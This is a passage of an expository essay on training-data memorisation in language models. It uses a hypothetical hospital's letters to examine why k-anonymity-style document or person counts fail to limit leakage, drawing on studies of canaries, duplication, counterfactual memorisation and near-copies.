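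A fixed threshold has a weakness. Say k is 50 and an attacker already knows 49 people whose records could have produced y. If the data holder releases y, the attacker learns that the dataset contains at least one more such person. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore add random noise to k each time the software runs the test. They prove that the release then satisfies differential privacy, so one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor e^ε plus a small δ. If ε₀ controls the noise, with smaller values giving more of it, then for any whole number t from 1 to k − 1

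ε = ε₀ + ln(1 + γ/t)

δ = e^(−ε₀(k − t))

Intuitively, a new person's record joins either a large group of possible seeds, where it makes little difference, or a small group, where the output would almost certainly fail the test anyway. The number t marks the border between small and large groups. With k = 50, γ = 4, ε₀ = 1 and t = 20, ε is about 1.18 and δ about 10⁻¹³, which is a strong guarantee. Lowering k to 5 and t to 1 weakens it considerably, raising ε to about 2.6 and δ to almost 0.02. These figures cover one released record, and the guarantee weakens with each further release.

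So a count can be part of a real guarantee, but this one requires a seed for each output. A language model doesn't use any particular letter as a seed. Its output depends on the prompt and on numerical parameters shaped by the whole training set.

Although the model uses no seed, an auditor could name each of the hospital's 10,000 letters as a possible one. The output would have the same probability whichever letter was named, so every ratio would equal 1. The output would pass with k at 10,000, even if it copied one patient's letter word for word. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a generator that ignores its seed always passes, because the test protects only the seeds. They used separate records to build the generator and protected those with differential privacy. A system that rewrites one letter at a time does have a seed, so the hospital could test each rewrite this way, but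 the test would not protect the letters used to train the model.

A k-anonymity rule could instead compare whole training sets. *Supervised Machine Learning with Plausible Deniability* (2021) defines deniability as the existence of other training sets that could have led to the same model. A stronger version also requires these alternatives to look statistically realistic, so that nobody can show they are made up. But the alternatives may all contain the same sensitive information. If a model reliably recites a patient's address, millions of realistic training sets might have produced that model, and the address could be in all of them.

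### Ranking a secret among its alternatives

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measure memorisation by comparing a secret with other values it could have had. They insert an artificial secret, known as a canary, into the training data. After training, they compute the probability of every possible value in the same format and sort the values from most to least probable. The canary's position is its rank, and its exposure is

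exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank)

In one experiment, researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. Of the 10⁹ possible nine-digit numbers, the model ranked the inserted one as the most likely. Its exposure was therefore log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 29.9 bits, the highest possible value. At rank 1,000 it would have been about 19.9 bits. A number the model had never seen could land anywhere in the ranking, and half of such numbers would score below 1 bit.

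Exposure measures how much the model helps an attacker guess a secret. An attacker would need about 500 million attempts on average to find the number without the model, but only one when trying values in the model's order of probability. A secret's rank in that order resembles the size of a group it hides in, because a secret at rank 1,000 has 999 alternatives to which the model assigns at least as high a probability.

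But a secret's rank does not determine how likely the model is to generate it. The model gave the full sentence with the correct number a probability of only about 1 in 25,000. It still ranked first because the runner-up, which differed by one digit, was about 15 times less probable. The most probable first digit was 0, so software that always takes the most probable token would have produced a different number. Conversely, a secret could rank second with a probability of 40 per cent. A rule that required a rank of at least 2 would accept this secret, although the model would reveal it in two out of five attempts.

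Exposure also requires a complete list of alternatives or a good sample of them. This is easy for a nine-digit number but not for a sentence about a patient's illness, which has no fixed format. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* notes that exposure is designed only for carefully crafted training examples. Exposure is therefore good for comparing training methods, as Google did with its email-completion system Smart Compose, but it can't certify that every real record is safe.

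### Why a count alone cannot limit leakage

A more basic limitation of the word filter, and of any rule that checks only the training data, is that it doesn't account for how a model is produced from that data. One procedure could ignore the hospital's letters and always return the same model, built from public text. Another could return a model that stores all 10,000 letters and, when a user types the beginning of one, outputs the rest. Both procedures receive the same letters, so the document and person counts are identical, even though the first model leaks nothing about the letters and the second leaks all of them.

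This rules out any useful general limit based on counts. Suppose that, for every training procedure, the probability of extracting a sequence is at most f(n), where n is the number of people whose letters contain it. The procedure that stores the letters reveals every sequence with probability 1, so f(n) must be at least 1 for every n from 1 upwards. Since no probability can exceed 1, the limit excludes nothing. A limit based on document counts, or on a complete list of which words occur in whose letters, would fail for the same reason.

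Nobody trains a language model in either of these ways, but realistic training procedures also differ a lot in how much they memorise, so counts may not give a reliable limit in practice. Carlini, Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of model with two different settings and got nearly identical accuracy. With one setting, they could extract a canary that occurred nine times, while the other led to much weaker memorisation.

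Recent models vary just as much. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions and planted canaries with four-digit codes. Each code appeared eight times. They changed only when the codes appeared and whether the learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the model, stayed constant or fell during training. The highest possible exposure for a four-digit code is 13.29 bits, and these were the medians:

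| Learning rate | Codes in first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.68 | 8.74 | 13.29 |
| Falling | 8.76 | 8.16 | 1.32 |

With a count of eight, the typical code could be the model's top guess or barely distinguishable from one absent from its training data. Moving the codes to the end of training increased memorisation in one case and nearly eliminated it in the other.

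Whether the customer's question also contained the code mattered even more. In the runs above, the code appeared only in the answer that the model had to learn. When the code was in the question as well, the model could copy it, and median exposure stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances. Without the code in the question, exposure reached the maximum by 16 appearances.

Other people's records can also change how easily a record is extracted. Schwarzschild and colleagues found a median exposure of 3.36 bits for codes that appeared four times when all the other canaries also appeared four times. With a mixture of rarer and more frequent canaries, the codes with four appearances reached 13.29 bits. So a hospital could make one patient's letters easier to extract by adding letters about somebody else, even if the patient's own letters and their counts stayed the same.

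The number of times a real name occurs is also only loosely related to how often it can be extracted. In the discharge summaries that Szep and colleagues used, it explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often they could extract a name from one Llama model. Counts may still help predict leakage under a fixed training procedure, but this needs to be measured for each procedure, and counts can't serve as a guarantee for all of them.

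### Training on text that is already anonymous

The best reply to the argument about the two procedures is to change their input. If the hospital first makes its collection of letters k-anonymous and trains only on the result, even the procedure that stores everything can reveal only anonymised letters.

This reply is correct, and it holds for any training method. Suppose an attacker had the anonymised letters themselves. The attacker could train a model on them in the same way as the hospital and then attack that model. Any attack on the hospital's model is therefore also available to somebody who has the letters, so

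best chance of linking a person to a record using the model ≤ best chance using the anonymised letters

If the right-hand side is at most 1/k, so is the left-hand side. The limit comes entirely from the anonymised collection, so training can't raise it.

This works only if the original letters don't influence the model in any other way. For example, the hospital can't use them to choose when to stop training, or start from a model that has already learned from them. A general model trained on web text may also bring in personal data from elsewhere. Boutet and colleagues acknowledge this about their own system and say that fine-tuning can't produce a fully anonymous model if the base model was not anonymous. Their word filter also isn't k-anonymisation in this sense, because the training reports still differ from one another and still contain the identifying words.

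The text is the greater difficulty, because almost any detail in a letter could help somebody recognise the patient. A cautious hospital would therefore have to treat the whole letter as a quasi-identifier and make it identical to at least k − 1 others.

A rough calculation suggests that longer letters would lose a larger share of their content if they had to match in groups of five. Suppose there are 10,000 letters like those in the earlier example, each with 20 points and two equally likely phrasings for every point. For a typical letter, the four most similar ones each differ from it in two or three points. Making all five match means deleting about 8 of the 20 points, which might be acceptable. With 200 points, the four most similar letters each differ in about 75, and the hospital would have to delete about 170 points, only slightly fewer than the 188 or so it would delete if it grouped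 letters at random. Real letters have more in common because doctors use templates, but most of the text left after deletion would then come from the templates.

The hospital could preserve more text by splitting the letters into sentences and keeping each one that occurs in at least k patients' letters. An attacker who extracted such a sentence could not tell which of those patients it came from, and would not see which sentences had been next to it. But the model would lose most of what makes each case different. Even a k of 2 would remove more than half of the passages that Ronaghi and colleagues' model copied, because they occurred in only one patient's notes. A model trained on the remaining sentences could learn how doctors write standard advice, but little about unusual illnesses or how one symptom led to another.

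Sentences that pass the rule can still be harmful, because anonymising the text does not remove the homogeneity problem. Suppose the letters of twelve former shipyard workers all contain the same sentence, which says that asbestos at the shipyard damaged their lungs, so it passes with k at 10. If the hospital treated no other workers from that shipyard, anyone who knows that a neighbour worked there and went to this hospital can work out the neighbour's diagnosis.

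Some secrets are shared by a group from the start. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues give the example of a company whose employees often mention the name of an unreleased product in private. Hundreds of people might write the name, so it would pass almost any minimum count. The model would still only have to reveal it once for the secret to be out.

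## Is a sequence safer when more training documents contain it?

In a k-anonymous table, each extra matching record lowers the risk for the people whose records it matches. An extra copy of a sentence in a language model's training data usually raises the risk, because each time training reaches a text, it adjusts the model's parameters to make that text more probable. A sentence with fifty copies therefore gets fifty of these adjustments.

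### How extraction grows with the number of copies

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* measured how duplication affects memorisation in GPT-Neo, a family of open models whose training data are public. The researchers grouped training sequences by number of copies, from two to about 900, and gave the models all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence. A sequence counted as extractable if a model, always picking the most probable token, completed it exactly. The models rarely completed sequences with only a few copies, but each doubling in the number of copies raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. With 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model completed 53.6 per cent of the sequences that had 100 copies.

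Some of the test sequences would have been easy for any model to complete. To estimate how many, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on different data. It completed about 6 per cent of them, compared with 40 per cent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) had models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters generate text without prompts, and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared. On average, a sequence with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. It would have appeared only ten times as often if the models had reproduced sequences in proportion to their number of copies.

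Extra copies have a shrinking effect in the prompted test and a growing one in free generation because the two tests measure different things. The prompted test measures the share of sequences that a model completes perfectly, which can't exceed 100 per cent. Free generation measures how often one particular sequence appears, and that can grow a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, while the sequence would still fail the prompted test.

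If repetition makes models reproduce training text, removing repeated text should reduce it. Kandpal and colleagues compared a model trained on a large collection of web pages with one trained on the same collection after repeated passages of at least 50 tokens were removed. In a million samples from each, the ordinary model reproduced 1,427,212 different training sequences of 400 characters and the deduplicated one 68,090, about a twentieth as many.

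The measured benefit of deduplication is smaller with prompting. *Quantifying Memorization* tested the same kind of pair and found that deduplication cut the success rate from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent for sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original data. It did not help for sequences with more than about 100 copies, probably because the software had missed copies that differed slightly.

Deduplication conflicts with a minimum document count because it is meant to leave one copy of everything, whereas a minimum of ten rejects anything with fewer than ten copies. A hospital that wanted both would have to count copies in the original letters first, then train on one copy of whatever passed.

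### Experiments that set the number of copies

Text that occurs often on the web differs from text that occurs once, which can distort comparisons between them. *Quantifying Memorization* reports that T5, a model trained to fill in gaps, restored at least 6.2 per cent of sequences with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1 per cent of those with 159 to 196. The sequences with fewer copies consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

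Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, avoided this problem by assigning the number of copies at random. They inserted book passages, invented biographies, exam questions and other texts into the training data of models with one or eight billion parameters, each text 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed web pages that already contained the same texts, so the counts were accurate.

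One way to read the results is to pick an inserted text and a text of the same kind that the model never saw, and ask how often the model finds the inserted one more predictable. A model that had memorised nothing would do so 50 per cent of the time. These are the figures for the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens:

| Copies | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
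|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 55.6% | 65.2% | 62.8% |
| 16 | 73.2% | 89.7% | 85.7% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One copy makes very little difference on average to how recognisable an inserted text is, but 64 copies make it almost perfectly recognisable. Personal details follow the same pattern. With the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already had the rest of a biography could infer a missing detail almost every time after 16 copies, while an attacker who had only the name did much worse.

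Wei and colleagues also put identical insertions into 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of text, and found that memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger set. In a table with one record per person, a class of ten limits the risk of re-identification to one in ten whatever the table's size, but requiring ten copies in a model's training data sets no fixed limit on memorisation. A count that proved harmless in a national archive could be risky in one hospital's 10,000 letters, and a larger model would memorise the same text from fewer copies.

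The training format also changes the effect. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, trained two three-billion-parameter models on the same material, including book excerpts that appeared 1 to 128 times. One model learned to predict text from left to right, and the other learned to fill in a missing middle section. For the second model, the software cut each copy of an excerpt at different points.

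They then gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and counted the next 32 as extractable if the model's probability of generating them was at least 0.1 per cent. As the number of copies increased, extraction from the left-to-right model rose and then began to level off, while extraction from the model trained with varied cuts rose more slowly at first but steadily, and was higher at 128 copies. Of roughly 337,000 test passages, only 3,279 were extractable from the left-to-right model and 2,230 from the other, so even text with dozens of copies often can't be extracted from a model of this size.

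### Many copies, one person

All of these experiments count copies, regardless of whose text they come from. Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021), in *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, also counted people. They trained a small next-word model on Reddit posts from a dataset of 140 million sentences by 4.4 million users. They then imagined a user who types something, as in an email program that suggests the next words, and keeps pressing Tab to accept the model's top suggestion.

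To find out what this could reveal, they ran the model through its own training data. At each point they gave it the words a user had written so far and checked whether its top prediction matched the next word. They collected every unbroken run of correct predictions and counted how often each run occurred and in how many users' posts.

The model correctly predicted 3,757 sequences that occurred in only one user's posts. Of these, 759 were longer than nine tokens, and 728 of the long ones had between 50 and 34,372 copies. Most came from bots, automated accounts that post the same message repeatedly. One bot had told people 5,377 times that their post lacked a required tag in its title. If each post counts as a document, about 96 per cent of the long sequences would pass a minimum document count of ten. A minimum person count of two would reject all of them, because each came from a single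 account.

A model can correctly predict a unique sequence without having memorised it. A model trained only on news articles correctly predicted 159 sequences that each appeared in only one Reddit user's posts. Inan and colleagues therefore measured how much more predictable each sequence was to the Reddit model than to a model that had not been trained on that user's posts.

Their measure uses perplexity, which is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives to each token. If a model gives every token in a sentence a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. For each sequence w that is unique to one user and that the model predicts correctly, they compute

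log(perplexity of w under the comparison model / perplexity of w under the trained model)

and report the largest value, which they call leakage epsilon. For the Reddit model it was 17.75. When they considered only sequences without repeats, it fell to 4.60. If the logarithm is natural, the comparison model's perplexity was about 50 million times higher in the worst case overall, and about 100 times higher in the worst case without repeats. Repetition therefore accounted for most of the worst leakage, but a factor of 100 for text with a single copy is still substantial.

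Inan and colleagues suggest shortening the list of sequences that a person has to review by removing any that the model predicts correctly for at least a chosen number of users. They say this filter is reminiscent of k-anonymity, but add in a footnote that k-anonymity is substantially more powerful, because the words leading up to the sequence will probably differ from user to user.

Suppose the sentence "The biopsy confirmed cancer" appears in the hospital's letters for 30 patients. An attacker types one patient's name and appointment date, and the model continues with that sentence. The attacker has learned this patient's diagnosis, even though the sentence is common. In a k-anonymous table, all k people share the quasi-identifiers next to a diagnosis, but the 30 patients share only the sentence, and the text before it can identify one of them.

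Like the bot messages, the address block in 40 of one patient's letters passes a minimum document count because it is repeated, and that repetition makes it easier to extract than a block with one copy. A high person count does not make text hard to extract either. The model will almost certainly reproduce the template sentence, which is harmless only because it reveals nothing about any particular patient.

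### Text that occurs once

Most of the evidence above suggests that models are less likely to memorise typical text when it is seldom repeated, but a hospital may not be able to rely on rarity to protect its records. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted six usernames from GPT-2 that came from a single training document.

A model may train on a text more than once even if only one document contains it. The text may occur several times within that document, as GPT-2's 87-character string did. Training may also make more than one pass through the collection. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled how often a model generated training sequences, however many copies each sequence had. This matters particularly to a hospital with a small collection, which might train on every letter several times.

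Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, studied sequences that appeared once in a model's training data and were too complex to guess. They measured complexity with ordinary file compression and kept only sequences that shrank by less than a fifth. They gave each model 32 tokens of a sequence and counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn its continuation into the true one. They repeated this on copies saved at different stages of training.

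The models did not reproduce the vast majority of these sequences, but they came close on a few and still did long after the single exposure. Some sequences seemed forgotten at one stage but came back later without further training on them. Small random changes to the parameters could also bring sequences back. An auditor who tests only the finished model could therefore miss text that a slightly different version would reproduce.

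It is less certain that the models learned all of these sequences from one exposure. Duan and colleagues removed sequences that shared a run of at least 30 tokens with another training example, but near-copies that shared only shorter runs could have remained. Two of their printed examples, a chat-room bot's help message and a website's product disclaimer, probably exist in many slightly different versions.

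Wei and colleagues' results also seem to contradict the idea that such memories last. When they inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished one-billion-parameter model showed no memorisation of them, even of texts repeated many times. Both findings could be true if models forget most early texts but keep a few, since an average over many texts would hide the exceptions.

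Inan and colleagues repeated their experiment with a newer type of model, similar to GPT-2, and with Reddit data that contained no repeated sentences. The leakage measure was still 11.96, which they attribute to the stronger memory of such models. They report that many of the worst sequences contained personal information that could easily single out a user.

### Why unusual words stand out

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) studied which texts a model remembers best when each appears only once in the training data. They trained models on 64-token sequences of web text after removing every duplicate. For each sequence, they measured how many more bits the trained model could save in compressing it than a reference model trained on much more text.

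In a model with 20 million parameters, the most strongly memorised sequences tended to contain the rarest words. Seventeen of the top twenty contained text in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mostly English. The sequence with the rarest words was in Japanese, and the model could reproduce it in full from a single token.

A likely explanation is that a very rare token prompts the model to reproduce the text that followed it in training. Thousands of different continuations follow a common word, so no single one becomes very probable. If a token occurs in only one sequence, the training data contains no alternative continuation. A patient's unusual surname might have the same effect, although Morris and colleagues did not test names.

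By training small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, they also estimated that models of this type can memorise at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. As the collection of real text grew, the model memorised less about each sequence. With enough data, it completed training sequences no more often than sequences it had never seen, so its remaining correct completions came from predictable wording.

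A model can store almost nothing about the average passage and still memorise millions of unusual ones perfectly. A model with eight billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as some models of that size have, that would average only 0.002 bits per token. But the storage need not be spread evenly. If a 50-token passage takes 150 bits to store, 29 billion bits would be enough for about 190 million passages, or one in every 1,600. This is a rough upper limit, because it extrapolates from much smaller models and assumes that the model stores nothing except passages.

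### Common text is more probable, but rare text can gain more

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, seem to find the reverse, that frequent sequences are easier to memorise than rare ones. But they call a sequence frequent if it is made of common tokens, however many copies there are, so an ordinary sentence in everyday words would count even if it occurred once.

Researchers trained versions of GPT-2 with an adjustable setting that rewards the model for being more confident about its training text. They then gave each version 32 tokens of a training sequence and calculated the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the next 16, so a lower score means a higher probability.

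| Type of sequence | Ordinary training | Extra pressure to memorise | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common tokens | 32.40 | 27.21 | 5.19 |
| Rare tokens | 36.76 | 29.69 | 7.07 |

Endings made of common tokens were more probable than rare endings under both types of training, though extra pressure raised the probability of rare endings more. If the scores are natural logarithms, the typical rare ending was about 80 times less probable than the typical common one under ordinary training, and about 12 times less probable under extra pressure.

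Zhang and Emami treat a low score as a sign of strong memorisation, but common words are easier to predict whether or not a model has seen the sentence. To separate the two effects, we can split the probability of a text into what the model would have given it anyway and what training on the text added:

log P(text, after training on it) = log P(text, without training on it) + gain

The gain is memorisation as this reference defines it. Here are two invented examples:

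| Text | Probability without training on it | Probability after training on it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 times |
| Sentence about a rare diagnosis | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁵ | 10 million times |

The model has memorised the rare sentence far more strongly, but an attacker is much more likely to see the template sentence. The template sentence has a probability of 0.3, so an attacker has a better than 95 per cent chance of seeing it within nine attempts. The rare sentence has a probability of 10⁻⁵, so the attacker would need about 300,000 attempts for the same chance.

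This removes most of the conflict. Zhang and Emami compare total probabilities, which favour common words. Morris and colleagues measure something closer to the gain, which can be much larger for rare words because they start from a low probability. The larger improvement for rare tokens in *Memory Dial* fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the improvement comes from changing how the model trains, and every version of the model had trained on the text.

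Extra copies increase the gain, so with enough of them even a very improbable private text can become likely to appear in the model's output. A rare sentence with one copy is usually still hard to extract, but the gain may be large enough for someone who already has the sentence to detect that the model trained on it.

### Leaving out one document or one person

Counterfactual memorisation, which Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues measured by training 400 models on each text collection, is a formal version of the gain. For a text x, it is

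mem(x) = average score on x of models trained with x − average score on x of models trained without x

The score can be next-token accuracy, as in their experiment, or the log probability. Kandpal and colleagues point out that measuring counterfactual memorisation requires the training data, so it is not a practical attack. It is more useful for working out how much a model depends on a particular document.

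The answer depends on what the researcher leaves out, as the three pieces of text from the hospital's letters show:

| Sequence | Copies left after removing one letter | Copies left after removing one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentence | 4,999 | 4,999 |
| Address block | 39 | 0 |
| Sentence about the rare diagnosis | 0 | 0 |

Removing one letter would hardly change how well the model predicts the address block, so the block's counterfactual memorisation would be close to zero when measured this way. Removing all the patient's data, including all 40 copies of the block, would show how much the model had learned from those copies.

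The idea behind k-anonymity makes some sense here, because if many patients' letters contain a sentence, removing one patient will usually make little difference to the model. But the model is still likely to reproduce the sentence, so a high person count does not limit extraction.

But with a strict minimum, one person's data can determine whether a sentence stays in the training set. Suppose the hospital trains only on sentences that occur in at least ten patients' letters, and a sentence occurs in exactly ten. Removing one of those patients lowers the count to nine, so the filter also deletes the sentence from the other nine patients' letters. The model's probability for the sentence could then drop from near certainty to almost nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues added random noise to their threshold because of the same weakness.

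### When learning requires remembering a single case

A rule that rejects rare text may also make the model less accurate. Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) that a system sometimes has to memorise single examples to be as accurate as possible. His argument applies to long-tailed data, in which many kinds of case are each rare but together make up a large share of the total.

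Suppose a hospital trains a program on 10,000 letters to choose a specialist for each patient. Common illnesses account for 80 per cent of cases. The other 20 per cent are divided among 2,000 rare illnesses, each accounting for one case in 10,000. By chance, about 37 per cent of the rare illnesses, or 736, will appear exactly once in the letters.

A program that ignored single examples would usually choose the wrong specialist for another patient with one of those 736 illnesses, unless other cases helped. These illnesses account for 736 of every 10,000 future patients, so ignoring single examples would lower accuracy by up to 7.4 percentage points.

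If all the single examples were instead flukes or clerical errors that would never happen again, the program could ignore them without losing accuracy. But one letter is not enough to determine whether it describes a fluke or an illness that will return. Feldman argues that when enough of the single examples belong to groups that will return, the most accurate strategy is to learn from all of them, including the flukes.

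The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Rare groups must make up a significant share of future cases.
- One example must help with later cases from the same group, and the program must be unable to work out the answer from more common groups.
- The goal must be accuracy close to the best possible. A hospital willing to lose a few percentage points doesn't have to memorise anything for this reason.

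Feldman's result also concerns labels, such as the name of the right specialist, not whole texts. Morris and colleagues point out that his definition covers the link between an input and its label, but not memorisation of the input itself. A program could memorise that a strange combination of symptoms belongs in neurology without being able to reproduce the letter.

Language models are somewhere in between, because each next token is like a label for the text before it. To predict medical letters well, a model may have to learn from a single case that a rare symptom goes with a rare illness. It has no such reason to learn that patient's phone number, which won't help it predict anybody else's letter. Inan and colleagues similarly argue that a model which has learned general patterns well should not need rare private details, but they note that models memorise them anyway. So Feldman's argument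 may explain why some single examples are worth remembering, but it doesn't justify everything that models remember.

If the hospital set a minimum person count of two, it would remove both the phone number and the only description of the rare illness. Boutet and colleagues' word filter did not reduce accuracy, but their test tasks involved only common conditions. Under Feldman's assumptions, any loss of accuracy would mainly affect patients with rare conditions.

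## What counts as the same record when texts are nearly alike?

So far, two passages have counted as the same only if they match word for word, but doctors often reword what they have already written. Suppose the patient with the rare diagnosis comes back six times, and each follow-up letter words the diagnosis slightly differently. The original sentence still has a document count of 1, although seven letters now contain the same information. The hospital could also count near-duplicates, which are texts that differ only by small edits, but this creates problems that a table of ages and postcodes doesn't have.

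### Similar texts do not form separate groups

If records 1 and 2 in a table have the same age band and postcode, and records 2 and 3 do too, then records 1 and 3 must also match. Because matching is transitive in this way, grouping records by identical values puts each record in exactly one class.

Similarity is not transitive. Take three short notes, and let one edit mean replacing, adding or deleting one word:

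- A: mild chest pain
- B: mild back pain
- C: severe back pain

Suppose note A is one edit from note B, and B is one edit from note C, but A is two edits from C. If notes within one edit count as the same, A's class contains A and B, C's class contains B and C, and B's class contains all three. The size of the class therefore depends on which note the hospital starts from.

With a minimum count of k = 3, B passes while A and C fail. Once the hospital deletes A and C, B has no near-duplicates left and fails the same test. Repeating the filter until nothing changes would delete all three.

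The hospital could instead group all notes that a chain of single edits connects. This restores transitivity, but the chain may connect very different notes. Two more edits turn C into "severe knee pain" and then "severe knee injury", which has no word in common with A. All five notes would form one group and pass at k = 5.

Fixed borders between groups would prevent long chains but would put some notes that are one edit apart in different groups. Data holders can accept slightly arbitrary groups in a table because they then blur or shuffle the values within each group, which makes its members hard to tell apart. Counting similar letters doesn't change their text, so they remain as easy to tell apart as before.

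### Longer text has lower counts

Every document that contains a long sequence also contains each shorter sequence inside it. So if s is part of t,

document count of t ≤ document count of s

and the same is true of person counts. These are invented counts for the hospital's 10,000 letters:

| Text | Document count |
|---|---|
| The patient | 9,800 |
| The patient was admitted | 6,000 |
| The patient was admitted with chest pain | 400 |
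| The patient was admitted with chest pain after a flight from Lima | 1 |

Nearly every letter contains a sequence of words long enough to be unique, if only because it includes a name and a date. If a sequence had to appear in at least ten documents, most two-word sequences would pass, but hardly any whole letters would.

As with the word filter, a minimum count for short sequences doesn't protect longer ones. Consider notes about three patients:

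- Patient 1: pilot treated for epilepsy
- Patient 2: pilot treated for asthma
- Patient 3: nurse treated for epilepsy

| Pair of neighbouring words | Patients | Person count |
|---|---|---|
| pilot treated | 1, 2 | 2 |
| treated for | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| for epilepsy | 1, 3 | 2 |

Every word pair in patient 1's note occurs in at least two people's notes, so the note passes a word-pair filter with k = 2. But only patient 1 has the whole note, and exposing it could harm them, because a pilot with epilepsy could lose their licence. This can happen with any k. If k − 1 patients have the same note as patient 2 and another k − 1 have the same note as patient 3, every pair in patient 1's note occurs in at least k people's notes, but still only patient 1 has the whole note.

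A model can also produce what looks like a leaked record when nobody in the data matches it. Suppose patient 1 had never visited the hospital. In the remaining records, "for" would be followed once by "asthma" and once by "epilepsy", so a very simple model that predicts each word only from the one before it would finish "pilot treated for" with "epilepsy" half the time.

With a fixed number of allowed edits, near-duplicate counts still depend on length, falling or staying the same as the text grows. If the tolerance grows with the text, say one edit for every ten words, counts can rise. Two differences would be too many for a ten-word sentence but acceptable in a twenty-word passage that contains it, so the passage could pass when the sentence failed.

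### How much near-copies add to memorisation

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether a model treats near-copies like exact copies. They inserted artificial 100-token sequences into 100 books, fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the modified books, and ran a membership inference attack. The attack's score was how often it ranked an inserted sequence above an unseen one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.59 when a sequence had one copy and 0.90 when it had ten. When nine of the ten copies each had four tokens replaced, the score was still 0.87. With 32 tokens replaced in each, it was 0.68.

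In a later paper, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye worked out how much each near-copy is worth. They measured how well an attack recognised the original sequence after training on it and its near-copies, then found how many exact copies would have had the same effect. From this they calculated a value called ρ, which is 1 if a near-copy adds as much to memorisation as an exact copy and 0 if it adds nothing. These are some of the results for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters:

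| Change to the 100-token sequence | ρ |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
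| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Three other models gave similar results for replaced tokens, and near-copies raised the risk of extraction about as much as they helped the attack. The researchers call this mosaic memory because the model assembles a sequence from overlapping fragments of several texts.

Memorisation seems to depend more on shared words than on shared meaning. Copies of a passage with 15 tokens replaced at random added more to memorisation than any of the paraphrases, even though the replacements damage the passage's sense. Among the paraphrases, those that kept more of the original wording added more. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning than the small existing models to which they gave extra training.

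For the rare diagnosis, an exact count of 1 therefore understates how much the model has seen of the sentence. If each follow-up letter changed about a tenth of the tokens, the six near-copies would count as about four exact copies (6 × 0.65 = 3.9). If the doctors had paraphrased more freely, the six might count as between one and two. These figures are rough because real sentences are shorter and how much a near-copy counts may vary with the model.

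| What the hospital counts | Result for the rare diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Letters with the exact sentence | 1 |
| Letters with the sentence or a near-duplicate | 7 |
| Patients whose letters contain either | 1 |

With k set to 5, the sentence would meet the threshold if we counted near-duplicates, just as the address block does when we count documents. The sentence would fail if we counted only exact copies, but that count would leave out the extra exposure from the other six letters.

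Near-copies are common in web data. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed very similar documents. They chose 100 sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each. They scanned 5 per cent of the collection and estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 further near-copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. A typical source was a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes, which share a template and differ in the name and a few facts. Deduplicating by 50-token passages would still leave about 2,500 near-copies of each sequence within 20 edits.

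Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of duplicated sequences in The Pile, the collection used to train GPT-Neo, also had a near-copy with at most four tokens replaced. Studies of repetition that count only exact copies in The Pile therefore attribute some of the effect of near-copies to exact ones. The figure can't show how often a rare private sentence has near-copies, because Shilov and colleagues didn't expect randomly chosen sequences to have many.

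### Blocking exact copies in the output

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that blocked every output exactly matching the training data but didn't limit what the model learned. The model still leaked training data when slightly changed prompts led it to write in a different style, and sometimes even with the original prompts.

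A model that has memorised "The biopsy confirmed cancer" is likely to give a fairly high probability to "Biopsy confirmed cancer" or to the same sentence in capitals as well. If a filter blocks only the exact sentence, the model can still generate one of these versions, which reveals the same diagnosis. Ippolito and colleagues conclude that definitions of memorisation based on exact matches are too narrow.

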